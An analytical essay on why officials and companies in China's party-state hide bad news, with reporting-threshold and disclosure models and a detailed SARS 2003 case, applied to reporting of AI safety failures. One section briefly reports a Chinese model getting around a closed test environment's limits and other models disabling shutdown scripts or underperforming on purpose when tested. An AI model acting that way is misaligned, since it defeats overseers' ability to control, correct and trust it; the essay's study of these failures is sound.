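# Incentives to conceal bad news in China's party-state and the reporting of AI safety failures

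## How bad news travels in the Chinese party-state and who oversees its AI developers

The Chinese party-state is a single hierarchy in which Communist Party and government bodies work side by side at every level, with the Party in command. Officials owe their posts to the level above them, so the people who most need to hear about a problem also decide the career of whoever reports it. Scholars of Chinese politics have used this to explain hidden epidemics and inflated growth figures. The argument now also comes up in debates about whether Beijing would hear of it if a Chinese company found that one of its artificial intelligence (AI) models had deceived its testers or slipped past its controls. That depends on upward reporting, in which people at a lower level of a hierarchy pass information to the level that controls their careers.

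### Appointments, targets and vetoes

China's government has five levels: the centre (the national leadership and the ministries in Beijing), provinces, prefectures (mostly cities with the counties around them), counties and townships. Each level supervises the one directly below it and chooses that level's leading officials. Local governments also do most of the state's work. *Local Governance in China*, a book chapter on how cities control pollution, puts their share of public spending at almost 70 percent. Beijing therefore relies on officials several levels down to carry out its policies and report the results.

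Within a city, the Party secretary outranks the mayor. An employee of one city's environmental bureau told the chapter's author that when a river runs black, the public demands that the bureau chief swim in it, but the Party secretary is the one who should. The chapter follows 781 city Party secretaries who served between 2000 and 2010. At the end of their tenure, typically about four years, 423 were promoted, 333 moved sideways and 25 were demoted. Most of them therefore had more reason to fear a missed promotion than a demotion. A good record did not guarantee promotion, since connections and loyalty to superiors also counted.

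Superiors judge that record through the target system, a set of annual goals that each level sets for the one below. The Diplomat's *Changing Cadre Incentives* (2024) draws on the political scientists Kevin O'Brien and Li Lianjiang to explain how officials rank these goals. Officials put hard targets, which are binding and measurable, ahead of soft targets, which are neither. Economic growth has been the most important hard target. A few goals carry a veto, so missing one cancels everything else the official has achieved. Social stability became a veto goal in the early 1990s.

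SCCEI's *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, summarises a 2025 working paper by Yi Chen, Qiang He, Jiaqi Liu and Li-An Zhou on workplace accidents that killed three or more people. The economists compared daily government activity in 276 cities during the 28 days before and after each accident. Until 2018, an accident hurt a local leader's prospects without ending them, and officials tried to make up the loss. Registrations of new firms rose by about 9.7 percent after an accident, and environmental penalties rose by about 2.8 percent. Then a reform made such accidents a veto item, and the extra effort disappeared.

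Recorded major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022, and the brief attributes the fall to the reform. But the figures come from official accident records, and a rule that ends careers over a third death also gives officials a strong reason to leave that death out. Comparing activity around recorded accidents cannot show how much of the fall comes from safer workplaces and how much from unreported deaths.

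Many officials also answer to two authorities. Before a reform in the late 2010s changed the lines of control, a city's environmental bureau reported both to the provincial environmental bureau, which followed the ministry in Beijing, and to the city government, over which the provincial bureau had no authority. For a long time the city also supplied much of the bureau's money, and some bureaus relied partly on fees that polluters paid. The bureau therefore tended to side with the city, and it often became what *Local Governance in China* calls a "silent partner" of the local government. The older arrangement still matters because it shows how an office set up to find problems can depend on the people its findings would embarrass.

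### Superiors and the public

An official in China can hide a problem from superiors, or the state can hide it from the public. Discussions of Chinese secrecy often conflate the two, but they need different explanations. Leaders who censor the press may still want accurate reports from below, if only because they cannot manage a problem they do not know about.

There are signs that superiors want accurate reports. *Local Governance in China* cites material released by WikiLeaks that describes superiors who distrust the growth figures lower levels submit and look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. The state has been less open with the public. When youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, the government stopped publishing the figure for a time, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), a history of Chinese AI policy by Scott Singer and Matt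 Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Suspending publication did not require anyone to withhold the figure from the Politburo.

Beijing can learn what a city has left out of its reports from newspaper articles or angry posts online, so censorship that protects the leadership's image can also protect a local official from the leadership. The Wuhan outbreak of 2019–20 is the best-known case in which withholding information from the public and from Beijing were both at issue. AI companies can report to the state without telling the public, so a lack of public disclosure is weak evidence about what they have told the state.

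### The bodies that oversee AI developers

No single agency is in charge of AI in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest, and the newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* calls it the country's top AI regulator. The CAC began by managing internet content, and above all it has wanted AI developers to keep their products from producing forbidden content. Singer and Sheehan describe CAC teams that audit how chatbots answer politically sensitive questions. The agency also keeps a register of generative AI services, to which it added 238 services in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

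The CAC's remit is widening, however. In May 2026 it and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and list "operational loss of control" among the risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

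The other ministries lean towards growth, to varying degrees. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make China a world leader by 2030, but it has since lost influence to the CAC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry and houses research institutes, some of which test models. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, became a central coordinator of AI policy after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Beijing decided that Chinese firms had to catch up. Even the commission has begun to address safety. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the commission's 2026 work report called for faster construction of a framework to prevent and control AI risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities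 started to build a common safety test for large models in July 2026, with data leaks and false answers among the concerns.

City and provincial governments mostly want AI companies to succeed on their own territory. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, has set a goal of building an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, which is likely to become a hard target for its officials. The online magazine Domino Theory reported that when the agent software OpenClaw became a craze in China, local governments offered office space and start-up grants while central regulators warned of privacy breaches and financial losses. The Chinese law expert Lu Xu told the magazine that Jiangsu's government feels under pressure because neighbouring Zhejiang has pulled ahead in robotics. A local leader in that position has little reason to look for faults in the province's best-known company.

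The companies are mostly private, unlike the city bureaus examined in much of the research on concealment. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), Pangyue Cheng and Ernest Lim's study of corporate charters, contracts and policy documents, found that the state typically holds minority stakes in AI firms and exerts influence through board seats and special shares, while founders and their managers run the business. Local governments steer firms with subsidies and selective oversight more than with orders. Companies also influence regulation. In April 2023, the CAC drafted rules for generative AI that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate. Baidu and other companies lobbied against the draft, scholars published objections, and the final version was softer.

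Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not capture every channel of state influence, and the treatment of DeepSeek suggests more state control than those documents show. After the company's R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, authorities in its home province, Zhejiang, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet its managers and told headhunters not to approach its staff. The state can evidently intervene in private companies. But because these companies are privately owned, no Party superior decides whether a chief executive gets the next job, so the promotion incentive cannot affect that executive as it affects a mayor.

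### From an engineer's test to the leadership

Alarming model behaviour means behaviour that an AI model's developers did not intend and that suggests the model could deceive, exceed its permissions or escape control. In August 2026, for example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese officials have described the same kind of behaviour. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drew up under the CAC's guidance, describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down and others that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It attributes these cases to industry reports and does not name the models or their developers.

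Suppose an engineer at a Chinese company sees in an internal test what the British institute saw. The route that news would take to the leadership has to be inferred from who employs, funds and appoints whom.

The engineer can dismiss the episode as a bug. Raising it might delay a launch and damage the engineer's relationship with a manager, and the engineer would face the consequences alone. Going outside the company could be far more dangerous. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports because they have access to information that might count as a state secret, and people in that position will think hard before calling anyone, including a regulator.

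Company management decides whether to report the finding outside the company. The losses from reporting it would be commercial: a postponed release, trouble over the product's registration with the CAC, nervous investors, and perhaps the goodwill of a city that helps fund the company. Money was already short in early 2025, when venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in a year. A company that has become a national symbol could also lose prestige. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, met both the premier and President Xi Jinping within weeks of R1's release. Staying silent is also risky, because an outside tester may find the same behaviour later, and the company would then have to explain to the state why it had said nothing.

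If management does report, it may well report first to a local branch of a regulator or to the city government itself. The evidence about officials applies most directly here. The city's leaders have put money and reputation into the company, and a scandal would count against them in the few years they have to earn a promotion. A local regulator that depends on those leaders for its budget would be in the same position as the old environmental bureaus. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that China's technology regulators can likewise lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently. It is uncertain how closely local AI regulators fit this pattern, because they may depend less on city leaders and AI safety may yet get hard targets of its own.

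At the ministry, an official who passes the report on may have to admit that a dangerous product went through the ministry's own checks. The official may also give a rival an advantage. Singer and Sheehan describe fierce competition between Chinese agencies, in which the order of signatures on a regulation signals rank and affects budgets and careers. A report can also stop at this level because the reader does not understand it, even if no one hides it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither China nor the United States yet has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security.

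Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee are at the top of the system. One of the committee's seven members, Ding Xuexiang, heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. The newsletter issue *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Ding has compared AI development to driving on a highway, where nobody can safely accelerate without working brakes. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". These leaders have no superior to hide bad news from, but they can still set a report aside because acting on it might reduce growth or lose ground in the competition with the United States. Their known preferences also influence what subordinates think is worth reporting. Some of their warnings concern dangers from abroad. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a stronger system of AI risk control and singled out the danger that advanced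 American models pose to China's critical infrastructure.

Not every report would have to go through all these steps. Liang's meetings show that the head of a leading company can sometimes speak directly to the top leadership. Academics can also pass information to officials. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a study of the China AI Safety and Development Association by Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, describes university experts as a main channel for policy ideas in China. The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the British institute. At the time of the study, it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models at home, but several of its member institutions did, so a finding could reach officials without the company's help. These routes work only if someone outside the company knows what to look for or someone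 inside it chooses to talk.

Some writers claim that China is more prone to AI disasters than other countries because of how its officials treat bad news. But China also has laws that compel companies to report certain technical problems, which might reveal what career-minded officials or worried executives would rather conceal. The claim therefore depends on whether the hierarchy discourages people from reporting alarming model behaviour upward and, if so, whether these laws can make up for it.

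## Models of when subordinates report or hide problems

An engineer, company manager or city official who learns of a problem can report it and take a loss now, or stay silent and risk a larger loss later. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this choice, most of them about sellers, lawbreakers or employees and only a few about officials in an autocracy. The models help show when hiding a problem is in someone's interest and which remedies could backfire, but they don't measure how often people in China hide bad news.

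### The reporting threshold

In a simple model, a subordinate who reports a problem loses R, some mix of bonus, promotion and goodwill. If the subordinate hides the problem, it surfaces anyway with probability q, and the subordinate then loses C. C is larger than R because superiors punish the cover-up as well as the problem. The average loss from hiding is therefore qC, and a subordinate who cares only about the average loss reports when R is less than qC, or equivalently when q is greater than R/C.

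Suppose an official loses R = 2 by reporting a problem and C = 10 if caught hiding it. The official reports when the perceived chance of discovery is above R/C = 0.2. If the official thinks that chance is 30 percent, the expected loss from hiding the problem is 3, so the official reports it. If the official thinks it is 10 percent, the expected loss is only 1, so the official keeps quiet.

Now suppose the leadership triples every penalty. The penalty is then 6 for reporting and 30 for discovered concealment, but the threshold is still 6/30, or 0.2, so nobody who was hiding a problem has a new reason to stop. The threshold moves only if the two penalties change in different proportions. Tripling C alone lowers it to about 0.07, so people report even when the risk of discovery is small. Tripling R alone raises it to 0.6, so the official who saw a 30 percent chance of discovery, and used to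 report, now hides the problem.

Campaigns against a problem can easily have the second effect. C is the sum of the penalty for the problem (2), which an honest reporter also receives, and an extra penalty for hiding it (8). If superiors triple the penalty for the problem and leave the extra penalty at 8, R becomes 6, C becomes 14 and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.43. Harsher penalties encourage reporting only if the extra penalty for hiding the problem grows by a larger proportion than the penalty for the problem itself.

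Veto targets are the extreme case. If a single failure already ends an official's career, a career penalty for concealment adds nothing, and reporting makes sense only if discovery is nearly certain. Only another kind of punishment, such as prison, would make the penalty for a concealed failure harsher than for a reported one. Severe penalties for failure may still do some good by giving officials a reason to prevent it. The model leaves out that benefit because it starts with a problem that already exists.

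It also treats q as a fixed number, but q depends on how long the subordinate expects to stay. Suppose a problem has a 5 percent chance of surfacing each year. The chance that it surfaces is about 19 percent over four years, roughly the tenure of a Chinese city's Party secretary, and 40 percent over ten years. With a threshold of 0.2, a secretary who expects to leave after four years hides the problem, unless the penalty would follow them to the next post, while one who expects to stay for ten years reports it.

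None of this requires an autocracy. A branch manager at a bank who discovers a bad loan makes the same calculation.

### Lenience for people who report themselves

The same inequality appears in the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argue that a state should set the penalty for confessing to a violation at or just below the average penalty for violators who stay silent. If the authorities examine one person in five and fine violators 10, those who stay silent pay 2 on average, so someone who confesses should pay 2 or slightly less.

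Such a large discount does not weaken deterrence, because violators expect to lose 2 whether or not they confess. The state saves the cost of examining those who confess and can often avoid imprisoning them. The discount should shrink as evidence accumulates, because a suspect whom the police have nearly caught has little to gain from silence. Kaplow and Shavell found that when violations differ in seriousness, the authorities should most often examine people who report no violation, since that is the report a violator would be most tempted to fake.

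They also thought real discounts were often too small. Even with a good discount, some people stay silent because they underestimate the risk of discovery or do not realise they have broken a rule, and others because they know they are unlikely to be caught. The reasoning also applies to private employers, who may go easier on staff who admit to drug use or petty theft than on staff they catch.

One assumption is that a company that confesses to a faulty product loses only the official penalty. Suppose that reporting the fault would also delay a launch and unsettle investors, for a loss of 3. Even with a complete amnesty, the company would then lose 3 by reporting and an average of 2 by staying silent. Reporting would become the better choice only if the state raised the penalty for concealment above 15 or discovered concealed faults more often.

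The other assumption is that the authorities keep their promise. A superior who controls careers can forgive a fault and later count it against the subordinate when deciding promotions. This happens in private companies too, but it is more serious where no independent court or employment tribunal can hold the superior to the promise.

### Loss across layers

In a hierarchy, bad news reaches the leadership only if people at several levels each decide to pass it on. If an engineer, a manager, a local regulator and a ministry official each do so with probability 0.8, the chance that it reaches the leadership is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. More than half of the bad news is lost even though each person passes on most of it. The chance would be about 66 percent with a probability of 0.9 at each level, and about 6 percent with 0.5.

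Making one of the four perfectly reliable raises the share of news that reaches the centre only to 51 percent. Adding a direct channel helps much more. If someone outside the chain also knows of the problem and tells the centre with probability 0.8, the news is lost only when both routes fail, so 88 percent of it arrives. This figure assumes that the two routes are independent. If both begin with the same engineer, who speaks up 80 percent of the time, at most 80 percent of the news can reach the centre, however many hotlines there are.

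A direct channel also changes behaviour inside the chain, because it raises q for everyone there. If the official with R = 2 and C = 10 faces an even chance that the centre will hear the news from somebody else, the expected loss from hiding it is 5, and the official is better off reporting it first. A hotline could therefore improve ordinary reporting even if it received very few calls.

The calculation assumes that no level considers whom the news would hurt, but Pan and Chen (2018) give a reason to doubt this. In *Concealing Corruption*, a study of upward reporting in a Chinese prefecture, they argue that every official in the middle of a hierarchy wants both to hide personal wrongdoing from superiors and to learn about subordinates' wrongdoing before it grows into a scandal. A middle level may thus block some news and look for other news. Ambitious officials have stronger reasons to do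 both. The way the prefecture handled its bad news, mostly by omission, fits this account.

A city government with no stake in an AI company might therefore be glad to report the company's failures, unlike one that has backed it. Pan and Chen apply their reasoning to any superior who controls subordinates' careers and answers to someone higher up, which also describes most corporate managers.

### What silence gives away

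The leadership can also draw conclusions from hearing nothing. Suppose that one company in ten has a serious problem. If 41 percent of problems reach the centre, silence about a company lowers the chance that it has one from 10 percent to only about 6 percent. If 88 percent reach it, silence lowers the chance to a little over 1 percent.

In 1981, two economists reached the stronger conclusion that a sender's silence can reveal everything the sender is hiding. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) considers a salesman or a regulated firm that tries to influence a buyer or a regulator by choosing which facts to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) makes the argument for sellers who know how good their products are.

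If firms' products have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 10 and every firm stays silent, buyers assume the average, 5. Every firm with a score below 5 then gains by proving its score. Once those firms have disclosed, the average among the silent firms is 7.5, so firms with scores between 5 and 7.5 disclose too. This continues until only the firm with the worst score has nothing to gain by disclosing, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. It requires no disclosure law, because buyers' suspicion of silent firms gives the others a reason to disclose.

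In Milgrom's version, the result depends on three strict conditions: communication costs nothing, the buyer can detect that the seller is withholding something, and the seller can omit facts but not misstate them. The second condition fails if the buyer doesn't know that there is something to withhold, and the third fails if the seller can falsify information.

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop partway when buyers cannot be sure a firm knows its own risk. Suppose that only half of the firms in the example have measured their risk, and buyers cannot tell which. A silent firm may be hiding a bad score or may not have one, so buyers judge silent firms less harshly. With these numbers, informed firms with scores below about 5.9 disclose, and the riskiest 41 percent of informed firms stay silent. Even if nine in ten firms know their scores, the riskiest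 quarter of those can still hide among the few that do not.

AI testing is much closer to Dye's case than to Milgrom's. A developer that publishes nothing about whether its AI model deceives testers may have found that it does, or may never have checked. Regulators could bring AI testing closer to Milgrom's case by finding out which tests a company has run, even before they learn the results, because a company that had run a test could then no longer appear not to have checked.

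### Choosing not to know

If silence protects companies that do not know about a problem, lawmakers could require companies to disclose whatever they find, but a company could comply with such a law by finding nothing.

Suppose a company can run a free test that has a 0.3 chance of finding a fault. If the test finds one, the company must report it and delay the product, which costs 2. If the company doesn't test, there is still a 0.3 chance that the product has a fault, and a fault has a 0.2 chance of surfacing and costing 4. The company's expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 if it tests and 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.24 if it doesn't, so it is better off not testing.

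The 0.3 appears on both sides and cancels out, so a company that thinks its product is probably dangerous has no more reason to test than one that thinks it is probably safe. The choice depends on whether 2 is less than 0.2 × 4, the same threshold as for reporting, applied one step earlier. The company would test if faults surfaced without testing more than half the time, or if they cost more than 10 when they did. With a 70 percent chance of a clean result, it would also test if that result brought a benefit of a little over 0.5 in sales or reputation.

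Stiffer penalties for concealment do not solve this problem. If the penalty for knowingly hiding a fault rises from 10 to 20, a company that already knows of one will report it and lose 2, but a company that never looked still expects to lose only 0.8 if the fault exists. The more harshly the law treats concealment relative to ignorance, the more reason a company has not to look for faults.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do. They find that fewer firms test when disclosure is mandatory, because the duty to disclose makes this knowledge less valuable to a firm in two ways. A firm that gets bad news can no longer hide it. A firm that does not test also looks better than it would under a voluntary rule, because customers assume that a firm with bad news would have had to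 reveal it.

Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite made a related point in 1985 about testing that costs nothing. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers know that any seller could have tested, so they take silence as a sign of bad results, and the seller may as well test and publish. A duty to publish all results lets buyers believe a seller who says it never tested.

Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to learn more, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. Their measure of welfare counts only the firm and its customers. An AI model that escapes control could also harm people who never bought anything, so suppressing bad news and failing to look for it are both more harmful than in their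 analysis.

They identify two solutions. The first is to regulate testing itself. A government that could dictate exactly what firms must test should also make them disclose the results, because firms could no longer avoid disclosure by not testing. In practice, regulators seldom know enough to do this well. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. An AI regulator would have to specify tests for kinds of misbehaviour that developers are still discovering.

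The second way out is strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then have no reason to care about the risk, because they expect full compensation, so a disclosure duty no longer affects whether the firm tests. The firm still wants to know the risk to set its price. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm can afford to pay for it, which may be realistic for a small leak of personal data but not for a disaster whose damages exceed the firm's assets.

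A disclosure duty also depends on the state being able to find out, at least some of the time, what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell justify this assumption by pointing to powers that private auditors lack, such as compelling testimony under oath and issuing subpoenas backed by criminal penalties. Such powers are of little use against a company that has no test results to seize, even when the government faces few legal limits on searches and questioning.

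Superiors can also prefer not to know about problems. Pan and Chen suggest that an official who lacks the means to monitor subordinates properly may leave a weak reporting system in place, then plead innocence and blame the lower level if a scandal breaks. In the reporting model, this lowers q for everyone below, even though the official hides nothing.

### Saying what the boss expects

In the models so far, subordinates know that their news is bad and worry about the consequences. News can also get lost when nobody has done anything wrong. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how ordinary performance evaluation can cause this. In the set-up, as described in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, a boss has a rough idea of some quantity and needs an estimate of it. An employee can work hard to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, the boss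 can judge the employee's work only by comparing it with that rough idea, so the employee has a reason to shade the report towards what the boss already believes.

Small distortions can add up when a report passes through several levels. Suppose that an engineer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an AI model would deceive its users, and everyone higher up expects a figure of 10 percent. If the engineer and three people above each move the figure halfway towards 10, the engineer reports 30, and the next three pass on 20, 15 and 12.5. Unlike in the example where news vanished at each level, the leadership receives a report every time, but the figure mostly reflects what the leadership already expected.

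Tying pay closely to performance normally encourages hard work, but in this setting it also strengthens the urge to conform. Prendergast found that firms may do better to give up incentive pay in order to keep employees honest. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) similarly concludes that firms respond to supervisors who play favourites by making pay depend less on performance and by adopting bureaucratic rules for handing out rewards. China's target system instead attaches high stakes to performance, but its measurable goals leave less room for a superior's personal opinion, so it may produce less flattery and more falsification.

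The assumption that nobody ever learns the truth is crucial, because when outcomes become clear, as with a bridge that stands or falls, a boss can reward accuracy afterwards. Evidence that an AI model might deceive people often stays ambiguous, since the same test result can look like a warning to one engineer and a bug to another. Conformity is therefore a more serious risk for AI safety than for fatal accidents, in American companies as much as in Chinese ones.

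### What autocracy adds

Most of these mechanisms work in any large organisation. The lawsuits over undisclosed risks that Polinsky and Shavell mention, for example, are American and concern drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. Autocracy changes the size of the penalties and the chance of discovery. Subordinates may risk prison as well as their jobs, and hidden problems are less likely to surface because there are fewer independent journalists and courts.

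Some theorists have argued that autocracy also creates its own information problem. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, begins with the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities regularly sent him all their prizes for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. A ruler whom everyone fears cannot tell real support from pretence. Wintrobe inferred that the more power dictators have, the more reason they have to feel insecure.

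Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, tested this reasoning with a formal model. In their model, a popular ruler always hears praise, and an unpopular ruler hears it more often the more repressive the regime is. Suppose a ruler has a 40 percent chance of being popular. If an unpopular ruler hears praise only 10 percent of the time, praise raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 87 percent. If fear makes people praise an unpopular ruler 90 percent of the time, praise raises it only to 43 percent, so the ruler learns almost nothing from it.

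But poor information does not always make the ruler less secure. Repression also makes it easier to call out the security forces, so a very repressive ruler can do so regardless of the praise. The danger is greatest at moderate levels of repression, where the ruler may choose to trust the praise and be wrong. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceauşescu, who was visibly shocked when a crowd assembled by Party officials began to jeer at him in 1989, and who was dead within four days. A ruler can ease the dilemma by letting some discontent show in a controlled way, for instance through partly rigged elections that the ruler could still lose.

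The model is about whether citizens support the ruler, which is a different kind of secret from alarming behaviour by an AI system, but two parts of the argument still apply. Fear makes reassurance less informative, whatever the subject. A leadership that distrusts reassurance can also act without good information, in this case by imposing precautions on every AI developer. Those precautions would slow down companies whose products are safe.

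A leadership can also get information directly from outside the hierarchy. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that some autocrats tolerate freer media for this reason. In their model, a dictator chooses how free the media will be. Freer media let the dictator see how well officials are doing and reward or punish them accordingly, but they also inform citizens, who may turn against the dictator. Rulers with plenty of oil can tolerate badly run governments, so they have less use for a free press. Rulers without such income need competent officials, so they have more reason to accept the risk.

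## SARS in 2003 and the reporting system built after it

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia that spreads from person to person, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and reached more than two dozen countries within months. Chinese officials hid or played down the outbreak until April 2003. The record of who told whom is detailed enough to examine how much of the silence came from officials protecting their careers and how much from laws and lines of command that would have delayed the news anyway.

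### From Foshan to the health ministry

The first known patient fell ill in mid-November in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province. According to Yanzhong Huang's chapter in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), health workers noticed the "strange disease" by mid-December. On 2 January 2003, experts visiting Heyuan, another Guangdong city, concluded that a virus was causing it. A doctor in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, told the local anti-epidemic station about a patient from Heyuan. Huang infers that the station told the provincial health bureau and that the bureau told the Ministry of Health, because a ministry team arrived in Guangzhou on 20 January. News of the disease therefore did reach the ministry from Guangdong, but it took about two months from the first case.

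When people in Heyuan rushed to buy antibiotics in early January, local newspapers called the virus a rumour and quoted officials who said there was no epidemic, according to *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, a page by the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

On 27 January, investigators from the ministry and the province sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret". Only the bureau's most senior officials could open it, and for three days none of them was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, where most staff had already left for the Chinese New Year holiday. The report did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious or call for strict precautions. By the end of February, nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 patients were health workers.

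Text messages about a "deadly flu" began to circulate in Guangzhou on 8 February. Three days later, provincial officials announced 305 cases at a press conference. They also reported five deaths, according to *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*, a 2004 report by the US Congressional Research Service. On 12 February, the state news agency said the outbreak was under control, and the government continued to say so until mid-March. After some newspapers questioned how officials were handling the disease, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage on 23 February.

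Sources disagree about when China informed the World Health Organization (WHO) of the Guangdong outbreak. Huang says around 7 February, while *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives 11 February. WHO officials said they received information about the outbreak only in mid-March. The most likely explanation is that China sent a brief notice in February and then no details for a month.

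### The undercount in the capital

SARS reached Beijing during a change of national leadership. The Party had chosen new leaders in November 2002, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, was due to install a new government in March. On 2 March, the first SARS patient in northern China entered the army's elite 301 Hospital, where the doctors knew little about the disease. Staff at the city's military hospitals were soon briefed on its dangers but were ordered not to publicise them, to avoid disturbing the congress. According to Huang, the city authorities hid the scale of the epidemic from both the Party leadership and the public.

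On 2 April, the new premier, Wen Jiabao, chaired a cabinet meeting on SARS. The cabinet relied on a briefing from the Ministry of Health and declared that the disease had "already been brought under effective control". The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told the press that Beijing had twelve cases and three deaths.

Jiang Yanyong, a retired director of surgery at the 301 Hospital, knew this was false. Colleagues at one military hospital had told him they were treating sixty SARS patients and that seven had died, according to ChinaFile's 2003 essay *How the Chinese Spread SARS*. *Atypical Pneumonia and Ambivalent Law and Politics* (deLisle, 2004) puts the deaths at seventeen. Jiang wrote to two television stations, accusing the minister of lying. Neither used the letter, but Time magazine obtained it and published the story on its website on 9 April.

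In mid-April, Beijing's official count was still only 37 cases. On 16 April, WHO investigators said publicly that the international community did not trust the city's figures, and one WHO expert guessed that the true number was 100 to 200. The Washington Post then reported that the city government had ordered more than 70 patients out of hospitals so that WHO inspectors would not find them. According to ChinaFile, taxis and buses drove patients around the city while the inspectors visited.

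On 20 April, the government admitted 339 confirmed cases in Beijing, about nine times the earlier figure, and 402 suspected ones. It removed Zhang and the city's mayor, Meng Xuenong, the same day. A week later, Beijing had more than 1,100 confirmed cases. In all, SARS infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349. *Emergence and control of infectious diseases in China* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2008) puts the mainland's share at about two-thirds of the world's cases.

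Jiang's letter added to several other pressures on the government. Travellers had carried the disease abroad, where foreign doctors traced it to China. On 2 April, WHO had advised people not to visit Guangdong or Hong Kong, the first such advice in its history. Within China, about 41 percent of city residents had already heard of SARS through unofficial channels. The Congressional Research Service points out that a disease leaves a government less room for interpretation than most problems do, because people are either sick or not. An AI model that deceives its testers inside a company's laboratory would be far easier to hide, because there would be no patients for foreign doctors to identify.

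### Careers, secrecy and divided authority

Scholars disagree about who deceived whom. Fidler (2004), in *China Confronts Public Health’s ‘New World Order’*, writes that the Communist Party itself orchestrated the deception until mid-April. Huang thinks lower officials misled the leadership. There is evidence for both views. The health ministry knew of the disease in January, and Jiang said the ministry had told hospitals to keep quiet during the congress. But the ministry did not have the military hospitals' figures, so its briefing to Wen would have been wrong even if it had passed on everything it knew. The top leaders probably knew early on that there was an outbreak, but not how large it had become.

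Huang argues that officials at every level distorted what they told their superiors because they feared that any mishap would prevent their promotion. The best evidence is that Beijing's city government hid its real numbers from the Party leadership. This fits Huang's explanation but does not prove that the city's leaders were protecting their careers. They apparently believed they could handle the outbreak alone, and they may also have assumed that the national leadership wanted no trouble during the congress. In Guangdong, the provincial government considered how an announcement would affect the local economy. Growth was important for promotion, but a governor could also worry about the economy for its own sake.

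Stronger evidence comes from the weeks after the leadership demanded honesty. According to Huang, when higher officials called for fewer SARS cases, the statistics then showed fewer. Some local officials had to sign pledges that made them personally responsible for cases in their area, whatever the state of the local hospitals. Such a pledge makes honest reporting riskier for the official, and Huang warned that officials who had signed one might well lie about the next outbreak.

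Secrecy rules would have silenced even officials with no career ambitions. In January 1996, the health ministry and the state secrets bureau classified the most serious infectious diseases as "highly secret" from the first case until the authorities announced them. A doctor or journalist who spoke before the announcement risked prosecution for leaking state secrets. Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the classified report with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong, which is one reason the doctors at the 301 Hospital were unprepared. A hospital in Inner Mongolia admitted its first SARS patient around 20 March but did not make the right diagnosis until early April.

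The law on infectious diseases made matters worse. A province could announce an epidemic only with the ministry's permission. Local officials had no legal duty to report atypical pneumonia because it was not on the list of notifiable diseases. China had no international duty to report it either. Fidler notes that the treaty rules then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

Secrecy law delayed the Guangdong report by three days and kept it from people who needed it, but officials could still inform their superiors, and the ministry learned of the outbreak. The law therefore explains why other provinces and the public knew so little, but does little to explain why the premier received false figures.

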